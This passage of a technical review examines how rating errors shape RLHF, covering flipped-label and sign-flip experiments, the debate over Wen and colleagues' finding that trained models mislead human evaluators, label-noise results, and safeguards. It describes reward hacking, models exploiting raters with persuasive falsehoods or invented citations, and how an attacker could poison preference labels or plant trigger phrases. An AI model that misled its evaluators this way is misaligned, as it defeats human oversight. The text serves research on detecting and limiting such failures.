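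The policy trained on flipped labels gave worse responses, but its mistakes were ordinary factual errors. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model credited the German people. The flipped-label policy wrote a long, fluent history in which "Tubal and Jabal" tribes arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". The policy trained on human labels also wrote at length and called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. A reader has to know some history to reject either answer, so neither is degenerate.

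Training can also succeed with very inconsistent labels. In the sentiment task of Ziegler and colleagues, raters picked the most cheerful of four continuations. Two raters made the same choice only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance, while two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. About 5,000 such labels were still enough to train a policy as good as one trained on 20,000. In 77% of comparisons, raters preferred the policy trained on human labels to the one trained on the review classifier, which was built to answer a different question.

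The same project had less success with summaries, where raters systematically preferred copied text. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labels entered training as they arrived, so some of a poor rater's labels might already have shaped the reward model before quality checks identified the rater. The summaries were dull but mostly accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries free of unsupported claims.

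### Rewards that are wrong at random

Averaging over many samples reduces random errors in the reward, but not errors the reward model has learned. Suppose a response gets its correct reward plus a new random error each time the policy writes it. Over 10,000 samples, the average error is typically a hundredth the size of a single error. If the reward model has instead learned from a misclick to overrate the response, it makes the same error on all 10,000 samples, and the average error is as large as a single one.

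In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems with deliberately useless rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. The same rewards often did little or nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which limits what we can conclude from the result.

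The researchers think training brought out habits the Qwen model already had, such as working through problems in computer code. A reward that doesn't depend on the response gives no particular text a lasting advantage, so random rewards would not be expected to promote degenerate text. Rewarding wrong answers is closer to a systematic error, but those gains were also limited to one family of models with unusually useful habits. The experiments did not test a reward model that has learned from a misclick and favours the same bad response every time.

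### Overoptimization without planted errors

Quality can also fall when raters are careful. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Human approval still rose at first and then fell as the penalty on the policy weakened.

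The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250. A policy's divergence can't exceed the average surprise of its responses under the base model, so this policy's summaries averaged at least about 250 nats of surprise, or more than 5 nats per token, since the task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. The base model would almost never have written such summaries, so training must have reached them gradually. They were certainly strange, but the published comparison only measured how often people preferred them to human-written summaries, which doesn't show whether they were unreadable or just bad.

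The researchers also optimised ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Although ROUGE involves no misclicks, when they used it for best-of-n sampling, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models. Optimising a measure can fail because the measure is only loosely related to quality, even if every measurement is correct. Experiments with flipped labels therefore need a comparison run without flips to isolate the effect of the wrong labels. Dubois and colleagues included one.

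### Runs that did produce degenerate text

No one reported degenerate text in the flipped-label experiments. Game scores and win rates fell, but the sample responses from AlpacaFarm were fluent. Averages could hide an occasional looping answer, but a policy that gave almost nothing else would have been hard to miss. Both clear cases of degenerate text come from Ziegler and colleagues, and neither began with a rater's mistake. In one, the sentiment classifier rewarded gibberish.

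The other resulted from a bug the researchers accidentally introduced while reorganising their code, which reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy was optimised for the lowest-rated continuations while staying close to natural language.

The effect was the same as flipping every label. Raters were still working during the run, and their instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The more faithfully they followed this instruction, the more strongly training favoured such text. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and found the problem only after training had finished.

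These continuations were fluent, but they count as degenerate because a careful reader would reject them at once. They also show that a limit on divergence from the base model gives little protection against common kinds of bad text. If a policy writes only one kind of response, in the same proportions as the base model, its divergence is −ln(q), where q is that kind's share of the base model's output. The sentiment task allowed a divergence of 10 nats, so a policy could write only text of a kind that the base model produced more than once in 22,000 continuations. A language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text could easily write explicit passages that often, while a long string of nonsense would be far rarer.

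The bug had this effect because it reversed all the labels at once. A single misclick could not have caused it, because thousands of correct labels on similar passages would have outweighed the mistake. One rater who reads the scale backwards does more damage than a misclick and less than the bug, and the amount depends on how many of the labels for a given kind of text come from that person.

### Did training teach models to mislead raters?

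In the experiments described so far, the errors were present from the start or came from a software fault. Training may also create new errors if the policy learns to write responses that raters misjudge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure this.

Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. The story model's reward came from either a reward model built for the task or a general one trained on users' votes between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each story answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

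| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

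Task accuracy barely changed. If these figures held in a new round of labelling, its labels would be much worse than the first round's. Taking a majority vote among more raters wouldn't help either, because if each rater independently approves 70% of wrong answers, a majority of three approves 78%. Some of these judgements are rating errors in the narrow sense, since a rater with an hour to read the story would often have decided differently.

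The bad responses were persuasive rather than degenerate. Wen and colleagues describe made-up or selective evidence, subtly flawed arguments, and programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When they trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the original study's code had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 before they reached the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. When they reran the original set-up, each trained policy gave the same letter,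 either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The reward model and the policy received truncated text, as the rater did in the earlier example. In most cases, neither had the information needed to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, so training could improve only the arguments for the answers. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy write an argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

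Truncation explains why the original policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain why the policy became misleading. When Chandna and colleagues restored the truncation and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their own test suggests that it was at least partly due to the older model or the order of argument and answer. They did not test those two factors separately, repeat the human evaluation, or rerun the other two experiments.

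Wen's team replied that they limited the reward model's view deliberately, because real raters often lack the time to check a long source and human judges in earlier studies had not seen the whole story either. They also defended the truncation as common in widely used training software, and suggested that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still face it. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

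The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. A real rater might be unable to check the story, and a reward model trained on that rater's labels would have the same weakness. A policy that has to answer questions about text it can't see is less realistic, because a developer who noticed would fix it. The experiment is still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when training rewards only how an answer sounds, but it is weaker evidence about training in which both the policy and the reward model can read the source.

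## How far the comparison with corrupted training data holds

A mistaken rating is a corrupted training example, which every kind of machine learning has. Web pages contain garbled text and photo collections contain dogs labelled as cats, yet models trained on them mostly work. Misclicks in a preference dataset affect training differently, because RLHF uses ratings to determine which responses to make more common, whereas pretraining teaches a language model to copy web pages.

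### One error and three learners

Suppose a base model writes 10,000 responses, 100 of them degenerate. Raters give a top rating to half of the other 9,900 and, by mistake, to one of the degenerate ones, and rate the rest lower. The dataset then contains 4,951 top-rated responses, one of which is degenerate.

An imitator learns to predict the text in its dataset. Its loss is the average of −log π(y) over the training examples, which is lowest when the model gives each response a probability equal to its share of the data. If a share ε of the examples is corrupted, a perfect imitator produces corrupted text about a share ε of the time. After training on all 10,000 responses, it would write degenerate text 1% of the time. The mistaken rating has no effect because this training doesn't use ratings.

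A developer can instead condition a model on ratings. The developer writes each response's rating in front of it, trains the model to predict the combined text, and later prompts the model with the top rating. The model then writes the kind of response that usually follows a top rating. By Bayes' rule, the share of degenerate text is

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0002,

or 0.02%, which is just the one worthless response among 4,951. Even a network that memorised this response would have no reason to give it a higher probability, because that would increase the loss on the other 4,950.

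Suppose one wrong label in 10,000 leads the reward model to give a worthless response 1.001 and every other response at most 1. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward then writes the worthless response every time. If that response only tied with the good ones, the objective wouldn't favour it.

| Learner | Degenerate share of output | What determines the share |
|---|---|---|
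| Imitator of all the responses | 1% | How common degenerate text is in the data |
| Model conditioned on the top rating | 0.02% | How often raters give degenerate text the top rating, compared with other text |
| Reward maximiser without a penalty | Up to 100% | Which response has the highest score |

The comparison with ordinary corrupted data works for the imitator and the conditioned model because the size of the error in the data limits the size of the error in the output. It doesn't work for the maximiser, which has no such limit. The maximiser is an idealised case, though, since a real policy has to generate the worthless response before training can reinforce it.

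### Conditioning as RLHF with a particular reward

For a single response y, Bayes' rule gives the conditioned model's probability as

P(y | top rating) = π₀(y) · P(top rating | y) / P(top rating).

The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The two are identical if exp(r(y)/β) equals P(top rating | y), which means that

r(y) = β · ln P(top rating | y).

Z is then the overall probability of a top rating, so conditioning on a top rating has the same target as RLHF with a KL penalty and this reward.

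The reward depends on how raters in general would judge the response, so it discounts rare mistakes. If 1% of raters would mistakenly give a degenerate response the top rating, its reward is β · ln 0.01, or −4.6β. A response that half of raters would rate top has a reward of −0.69β. For any β, this gap of 3.9β reduces the odds of the degenerate response relative to the other by a factor of 50. A reward table built from single ratings would instead give one in 100 such degenerate responses the maximum score and the rest the minimum.

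In practice, a model has to estimate P(top rating | y) from ratings of similar text. If the only rating for a whole kind of response is a mistake, the estimate may be close to 100%. Even then, conditioning can make a response at most 1/P(top rating) times as likely as it was under the base model, because P(top rating | y) can't exceed 1. In the example, that limit is about 2, so if a truncated display led raters to give every degenerate response the top rating, the conditioned model would write degenerate text about 2% of the time, up from 1%.

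The protection weakens when the developer asks for a rarer rating.

| Share of other responses with the rating | Degenerate output if raters misrate 1% of degenerate responses | Degenerate output if raters misrate all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 99% |

In the second row, random slips give degenerate responses the rating as often as other responses get it, so the rating does not distinguish between them and the degenerate share stays at 1%. In the last two rows, degenerate responses get the rating more often than other responses, so asking for it makes degenerate output more common than it was in the data.

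Under the reward formula, giving the ratings more weight suppresses random errors and amplifies systematic ones, provided the estimates of P(top rating | y) are accurate. Suppose the reward is ln P(top rating | y) and β is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies each response's base probability by the tenth power of P(top rating | y), which is the probability that ten independent raters would all give it the top rating. With random slips on 1% of degenerate responses, the degenerate share falls from 0.02% to about 1 in 10¹⁹, because ten raters would almost never slip on the same response. With the truncated display, it rises from 2% to 91%, because all ten would make the same mistake. If a single misclick determines the estimate, the extra weight amplifies that error too.

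### Should developers condition on ratings instead?

Advocates of conditioning consider it better than RLHF for current language models, partly because it preserves variety. RLHF tends to remove any variation that affects the reward, whereas a conditioned model should reproduce the whole range of text that earned a given rating. That would help a user who wants to choose among different drafts.

They also value being able to ask for a high but not extreme rating. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 10, and decent responses get an 8 about 30% of the time and a 10 once in 1,000 times. Suppose also that degenerate responses make up 1% of the text, and that raters who read the scale backwards give 1% of those responses a 10. A request for a 10 then produces degenerate text 9% of the time, as in the third row of the table, while a request for an 8 avoids nearly all of these errors. In this approach,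 which researchers call quantilisation, the developer samples from the better part of ordinary behaviour instead of looking for the very best.

The same advocates concede that conditioning tends to perform worse. The model has to learn the distribution of text at every rating, which is harder than learning to produce highly rated text. They also accept that a conditioned model exploits raters' mistakes more as the requested rating becomes more extreme.

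Critics question whether conditioning on ratings preserves variety. They point to text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on highly rated samples without reinforcement learning. Its answers were so repetitive that people at first blamed RLHF. Others replied that OpenAI had published few details and that the model may have trained on the same samples too many times. Neither side had measurements of variety from a language model conditioned on ratings, so the question remains open.

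Another objection is that RLHF also produces a model that assigns a probability to each possible next token, and developers can sample from it as broadly or narrowly as from any other model. Developers also read samples and reject policies that merely fool the reward model, so they don't always accept the policy that scores highest. The proponent of conditioning, who had described RLHF as a search for the highest available score, later admitted that this was imprecise.

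The critics are right that much of the supposed difference between RLHF and conditioning on a top rating comes from the choice of reward and β, since RLHF with the reward β · ln P(top rating | y) has the same target as conditioning. But the two methods reach that target differently. A conditioned model learns from a fixed collection of rated text, though it may still generalise badly from those ratings. Reinforcement learning generates new responses and can move step by step towards text that no rater has seen.

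### Image classifiers under heavy label noise

A 2017 result on images is a common reason for optimism about noisy labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained standard image classifiers after adding many randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, then tested them on images with clean labels.

| Dataset | Random labels added per correct label | Accuracy |
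|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | 5 | 70% |

In the ImageNet figure, an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's top five guesses. Each of the three figures is for the network that did best at that noise level. A perceptron, the simplest network in the comparison, still identified 40% of digits correctly when trained with 100 random labels for every correct one.

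The correct label remained the most common one even when 86% of the labels were wrong. With 20 random labels for every label certain to be correct, an image of a 3 gets the label "3" about 14% of the time and each of the other nine digits about 9.5% of the time. The 14% includes random labels that are right by chance.

Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to averaging. Training adjusts the network after each batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from the slightly more common correct labels add up. With very large batches, noise shrinks the useful adjustment without changing its direction.

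Training on noisier labels requires a larger dataset. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The complete dataset therefore grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples. Correct labels also always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones.

In another test on MNIST, the researchers kept 20 noisy labels for every correct one but made one wrong digit more common than the others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. Choosing a wrong digit that networks often confuse with the right one, such as a 7 for a 1, made little difference.

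In all the experiments, a wrong label could depend only on an image's true class. In RLHF, however, a rater who favours long responses, or whose display cuts them off, makes errors that depend on the response itself. The researchers also assumed that the errors were not deliberate.

Heavy random noise in preference labels would mostly weaken the training, at least where raters had compared similar responses many times. A pair of responses has only two possible labels, so if 20 random labels were added for every correct one, about 48% of all labels would be wrong. Given enough comparisons, the reward model would still rank a clear explanation above a repeated word, but the reward gap would be at most ln(11/10), or about 0.1. A small gap doesn't affect a classifier's output, which is just the most likely label, but it does affect a policy, whose probabilities depend on the gap divided by β.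 At β = 0.1, this gap would multiply the odds in favour of the explanation by only 2.6.

The damage also depended on where the wrongly labelled images came from. On CIFAR-10, adding photos from a related dataset did about half as much damage as mislabelling CIFAR-10's own photos, and adding images of static with random labels did no measurable damage. The static case resembles a dataset in which a few gibberish responses have wrong ratings. A reward model trained on that dataset could still rank ordinary responses accurately.

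But accuracy on ordinary photos doesn't show how the network classifies static. Nobody using a photo classifier would search all possible images for the one it most confidently classifies as a dog. RLHF searches text in a similar way, because training increases the probability of the responses that score highest on the reward model among those sampled. Similar labeling errors could therefore matter a great deal in RLHF, even if wrong labels on static do no harm in the image test.

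### The debate over human ratings

Zack M. Davis applied the image results to AI risk in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional dialogue between Doomimir and Simplicia. Doomimir expects any sufficiently powerful AI built with current methods to pursue goals fatal to humanity. Simplicia finds the evidence from existing systems more encouraging.

Doomimir argues that human raters will give high ratings to actions that only look good, so training will favour a system that models how it earns its ratings over one that adopts the goals its developers intended. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy, but she asks how it fits with networks that learn to recognise digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one. From that result, she expects biased ratings to make an AI slightly worse, not deadly. She also admits that the image experiments might not apply to powerful AI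 and that both outcomes could be possible for different kinds of system. The dialogue ends before Doomimir presents his own evidence.

In the comments, johnswentworth continued Doomimir's side of the argument. The main reply to Simplicia was a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky holds that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so a network that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also predict their errors. Maximising those predicted ratings will then lead it to the cases that people misjudge.

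On this view, the image experiments fit Yudkowsky's claim. Doomimir's side read the skewed-noise graph as showing that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% once a wrong digit became as common as the right one. We would expect this fall if the network chose at random between two equally common labels. If the wrong digit had been more common, the network would presumably have learned to give it almost every time. With human ratings, the problem arises when most raters make the same mistake.

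Simplicia's side replied that mislabelling a 1 as a 7 in a large minority of cases is also a regular, easily described error. If such errors were as dangerous as Yudkowsky suggests, accuracy should have dropped steadily as they became more common, but it hardly changed until the wrong label was as common as the right one.

Doomimir's side attributed this to how classifiers give their answers. If 20% of the 1s are labeled "7", a well-trained network shown a 1 gives "7" a probability of about 20%. It outputs only the most likely digit, so the error stays hidden until the wrong label becomes more common than the correct one. Another commenter objected that this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on ImageNet fell well before any wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. With five random labels per correct one, the correct class still has about 17% of the labels and each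 wrong class has less than 0.1%. The decline probably came from a shortage of data, since training on noisy labels requires more correctly labeled examples.

A language model usually samples its answers, so it lacks some of the classifier's protection. A model that imitates data with 20% wrong answers would give wrong answers about 20% of the time. Choosing the most common response doesn't always help. Suppose 99% of the training responses are good explanations of why the sky is blue, each worded differently, and the other 1% are the single word "Blue". The most common response is "Blue". Choosing the most likely next word at each step would avoid this if more responses began with "The" than with "Blue", but choosing the most likely complete response would not.

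An example with two decks of cards, adapted from the comments, shows why the pattern of errors can matter as much as their number. Every card in one deck should say 0 and every card in the other should say 1, but a third of the cards in each are wrong. If the wrong cards are scattered at random, a learner that always guesses the most likely number will guess 0 for the first deck and 1 for the second, and would be right every time on corrected decks. If every third card is wrong, the error rate is the same, but the learner can pick up the pattern and will then be wrong on a third of the corrected cards.

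Both sides also cited OpenAI experiments in which a strong language model learned from a weaker model's labels. Larger strong models copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes, which supports Simplicia. Doomimir's side roughly estimated that, on language tasks where the weak model was right about 60% of the time, the strong model rejected about 10% of the weak model's correct labels and accepted about 70% of its wrong ones. The strong model would then be wrong on 6% + 28% = 34% of the questions, and most of its errors would match the weak model's.

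A match doesn't prove that the strong model learned the mistake from the label. The same questions could be hard for both models, which would then make some of the same errors even if they had trained on correct answers. The commenter who raised this objection thought a better reason for doubt was that the strong model copied many more errors when they were easy to predict. That finding supports the distinction between random and systematic errors more directly than the image experiments do.

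### What raters can and can't be fooled by

The two sides also disagreed about how far training would lead a model to exploit raters. One example, which the commenters took from Paul Christiano, is a video that offers the viewer $100 for labelling it as an apple. A network that has learned to recognise apples would be unaffected by the offer, while one that has learned to predict what people will click might label the video as an apple. The two networks could label every ordinary video the same way, so a developer couldn't tell from accuracy on those videos which network they had trained.

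Simplicia doubted that language models would bribe or threaten their raters, partly because the KL penalty discourages text that is unlike the base model's. Doomimir answered that the web contains plenty of threats and promises, so they aren't especially improbable under a language model trained on it. Doomimir is right on this point, because the penalty only discourages text that is rare under the base model.

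But Doomimir's side agreed that threats and bribes are poor ways to earn high ratings, since raters know the model can't carry them out. It considered other errors more likely. Raters may share a popular misconception and reward answers that repeat it. They may like detailed citations but lack the time to check them, which would teach a model to invent sources. These answers are fluent and fairly common in the base model's output, and careful raters may all approve them, so neither a KL penalty nor a majority vote gives much protection against them.

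Nearly everyone who reads a degenerate response, such as two hundred repetitions of "blue", will reject it, so a majority of raters can prefer one only if something prevents them from seeing what they are rating. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for plausible falsehoods than for worthless text, where the greater danger is a response that has only one rating.

Rolnick and colleagues could measure the effect of noise because they had test images with trustworthy labels, and they stress that such test sets are still necessary when the training labels are noisy. But researchers often evaluate an RLHF model by asking people to compare its responses, and those people may make the same mistakes as those who labeled the training data. As Doomimir's side pointed out, such a test can't detect errors that both groups share. The experiments with a weaker model's labels avoid this problem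 because the researchers know the correct answers.

Another commenter asked how many errors a powerful AI could make before causing a catastrophe. An accuracy of 91% is impressive for digits with so many wrong labels, but a system making 50 independent decisions with that accuracy would have less than a 1% chance of getting them all right. Others replied that a system able to reflect on its decisions wouldn't make independent errors, because it could notice when a decision was out of character. The stakes are usually much lower for a chatbot that sometimes writes gibberish. At a rate of 0.02%, a million responses would include about 200 degenerate ones, which would annoy users but be easy to recognise.

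### When someone chooses the errors

Random errors in training data do little damage mainly because they scatter across the dataset and correct examples outweigh them. An attacker can avoid both by choosing which examples to change.

Suppose a model is trained to imitate 10 million web documents, 100 of which come from an attacker. If the attacker's documents look like any others, the model writes text like theirs about once in 100,000 documents. But if each one contains an unusual phrase that appears nowhere else, followed by gibberish, then every example of what follows that phrase is corrupt. A model that has learned the pattern would write gibberish nearly every time it saw the phrase. Adding another 100 million ordinary documents wouldn't help, because none of them would show what should follow the phrase. In this idealised case, the attacker needs enough documents for the model to learn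 the pattern, but their share of the dataset doesn't matter.

The same reasoning applies to preference labels. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons pair repetitive text with a clear explanation. Randomly flipping 1% of the labels would corrupt about 1,000 of them, but only about one of these 100. The explanation would still win 99 comparisons and lead by about 4.6 units of reward. An attacker who reversed 73 of the 100 would corrupt less than 0.1% of the dataset, yet the repetitive text would lead by about 1 unit. At β = 0.1, that lead would multiply the repetitive text's odds against the explanation by about 20,000.

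Corrupting ratings takes more steps than corrupting text for imitation. In imitation, the attacker's web documents contain the text that the model will learn to write. A corrupted preference label only changes the reward, so the policy must also produce something close to the favoured response during training. The corrupted labels must also outnumber the correct ones on similar responses, unless the attack uses prompts that no honest rater has seen. But reinforcement learning can make a response with a modestly higher reward take up most of the output, whereas imitation doesn't tend to exaggerate what the model learns.

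Errors can be just as concentrated without an attacker, for instance when a display cuts off long responses or a software fault reverses the labels for a single type of task. Such errors could make up a tiny fraction of the dataset but most of the labels for the responses they affect.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Treating a wrong rating like any other corrupted example is reasonable when:

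- the model imitates its data or conditions on a rating that good responses often receive, because the output then contains errors at roughly the rate that the data allow;
- the errors are random and similar responses have many correct labels, because the correct response then keeps the higher reward;
- the reward has a maximum that good responses regularly reach, and a KL penalty preserves the base model's ratio between them and the misrated response.

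The comparison fails when:

- training maximises reward with little or no penalty, and the policy can reach a response whose mistaken score is the highest;
- most raters make the same mistake about a kind of response, because more labels then strengthen the error;
- the errors are concentrated on responses with few other labels, whether through an attack, a fault or a single unlucky click;
- the people who evaluate the finished model share the original raters' mistakes, so the damage doesn't appear in the test.

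## Ways to catch or limit rating errors

Mistaken labels are easiest to correct before training begins, while someone can still review the two responses. Once a wrong label has shaped the reward model, developers can mostly just limit how much it raises the reward for a bad response. Each safeguard stops only some errors, and several that work well against random slips don't catch errors that raters share because they misread something in the same way.

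### While people are labelling

The simplest safeguard is to label each pair more than once. If raters err independently on 5% of clear pairs, the majority vote of three raters is wrong on 0.7% of them, at three times the cost of a single label. A developer can get the same final answers for almost a third less by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. That happens on 9.5% of clear pairs, so a clear pair needs 2.1 labels on average.

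More labels don't help when raters share the reason for their mistake. If a display cuts off a response before it starts looping, and 90% of raters prefer that response as a result, a majority of three raters will prefer it 97% of the time, so the developer has to fix the display.

Showing one rater the same pair twice tests how careful that rater is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who reads carefully a share η of the time and otherwise picks at random. Even two careful readings may disagree, with probability δ/2. The two answers then match with probability

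½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ = 0.1, a rater who is careful 95% of the time gives matching answers on 93% of repeated pairs, and a rater who is careful 80% of the time does so on 86%. A developer would need roughly 220 repeated pairs to tell these two raters apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

Companies more often have an expert check a sample of each rater's labels, but differences in taste make careless raters hard to identify this way. Suppose each careful person, including the expert, has a 70% chance of choosing response A. A perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert on 58% of such pairs, and someone who answers at random a fifth of the time agrees on 56%. For three datasets with many close calls, Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. They point out that a company with that much expert time could have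 the experts do the labelling.

The comparison favours repeated pairs, but this result depends on the value of δ. Raters who remember their first answer would also look more careful than they are.

Test questions with known answers also catch raters who consistently read the scale backwards, which repeated pairs would not. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such questions need a clear answer and should look like all the others. They choose the pairs for which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and experts can then check these. On most of six datasets, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred questions, because raters can learn to recognise a smaller set.

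They tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Some test questions were ordinary pairs chosen in this way, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers then compared people who got every test question right with people who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy between the two groups on the remaining questions was larger when the test questions were ordinary pairs. This shows only that ordinary pairs are better at separating careful raters from careless ones, although the paper describes it as a stronger influence on behaviour.

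A pass mark of 100% would also exclude some good raters. Someone who misclicks once in 100 labels has a 39% chance of missing at least one of 50 test questions. The questions need to cover the faults that matter. For example, the test will not detect a truncated display unless some questions include a long response that becomes incoherent near the end.

Companies can tie pay to these checks. In the contract that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse, raters get a base wage and a bonus if their test answers pass a threshold. With more questions, a company can measure a rater's care more precisely, but a rater who knows this can do just enough work to pass. The variance in who earns the bonus therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if raters never adjusted their effort.

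*How Humans Help LLMs* finds that pay which rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus. The employer's loss, relative to a company that could observe quality directly, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so quadrupling the checks cuts the loss to a quarter. With a single bonus, quadrupling them cuts it to a little under half. These results come from mathematical models of how people trade effort against pay, and the Prolific experiment compared types of question, so neither shows how much a bonus improves real labels.

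A bonus for answering test questions correctly should reduce skimming, since it rewards attention, but careful people will still misclick. If the correct answers come from the majority view, the bonus also rewards raters for guessing what other people would choose.

### While fitting the reward model

Label smoothing prevents a single label from creating an unlimited reward gap. It treats each recorded choice as right with probability 1 − α, which changes the loss for a pair to

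−(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log(1 − σ(Δ)),

where Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The second term grows as the gap widens, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap:

Δ = ln((1 − α)/α).

With α = 0.1, a misclick still puts the wrong response ahead by a gap of 2.2, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds against the good answers by about 3.5 billion. If good answers make up 10% of the base model's output, a wrong response with more than about 24 nats of surprise will still be rarer than they are. The two hundred repetitions of "blue", at 35 nats, would stay rare, while the single word "Blue", at 5 nats, would dominate the output.

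Label smoothing also limits the reward gap between responses when the labels are correct. A thousand unanimous labels against a looping response put it only 2.2 units below the explanation that raters preferred. Ordinary smoothing softens every label equally, while iterative data smoothing softens labels more where there are few comparisons.

### Finding the suspect labels

Several methods try to identify wrong labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF data, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the reward gap for each pair across the models. For about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average, even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

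In one pair with an average gap near zero (0.0027), a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program the user was looking for. A rater could reasonably have chosen either.

The researchers compared the vote with GPT-4's preferences on separate validation pairs, in groups of 500. GPT-4's preferences matched 95.6% of the human labels in the group with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. The researchers also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the most negative gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, but flipping those labels made the same pairs useful for training.

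They then compared ordinary training with four alternatives. One flipped the suspect labels, and another subtracted a margin from each score gap so that the model had to separate strongly preferred responses further. The other two combined the margin with either flipping or smoothing the suspect labels. Ordinary training and the margin alone scored best on the original validation labels, but the versions that corrected suspect labels did better overall when GPT-4's labels were also counted.

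Wang and colleagues also trained policies using PPO without a KL penalty. Late in training, the policy's divergence from the base model rose rapidly and unevenly with the uncorrected reward models, but steadily with the corrected ones, and with the corrected ones the text stayed about as predictable as before. GPT-4-turbo judged the policies trained with the corrected models clearly better on harmful prompts and somewhat better on requests for help.

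All this noise was natural, which makes the test more realistic than one with artificially flipped labels, but it also means that nobody knew which labels were wrong. The ten models and GPT-4 may share a bias toward long or confident answers, in which case flipping a label could replace a person's sound judgement with that bias. The method also requires training ten extra reward models.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar rule to simulated robots while labels are still arriving. It ignores labels that the reward model rates as improbable, with more tolerance early in training, and reverses a label if the model gives the recorded choice less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. Early sorting mistakes can lead to more of them, so it first trains the reward model on a bonus for exploring so that the model doesn't start from random scores. In tests with artificially flipped labels,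 it reports much better results than earlier methods.

### Treating wrong labels as outliers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* proposes a method called R³M, which gives each label its own correction δ. The model's probability for the recorded choice becomes σ(Δ + δ), and training minimises

−log σ(Δ + δ) + λ|δ|.

The second term is an l1 penalty, which keeps a correction at exactly zero unless the label is hard to explain without one. For a given reward gap, the best correction is

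δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0).

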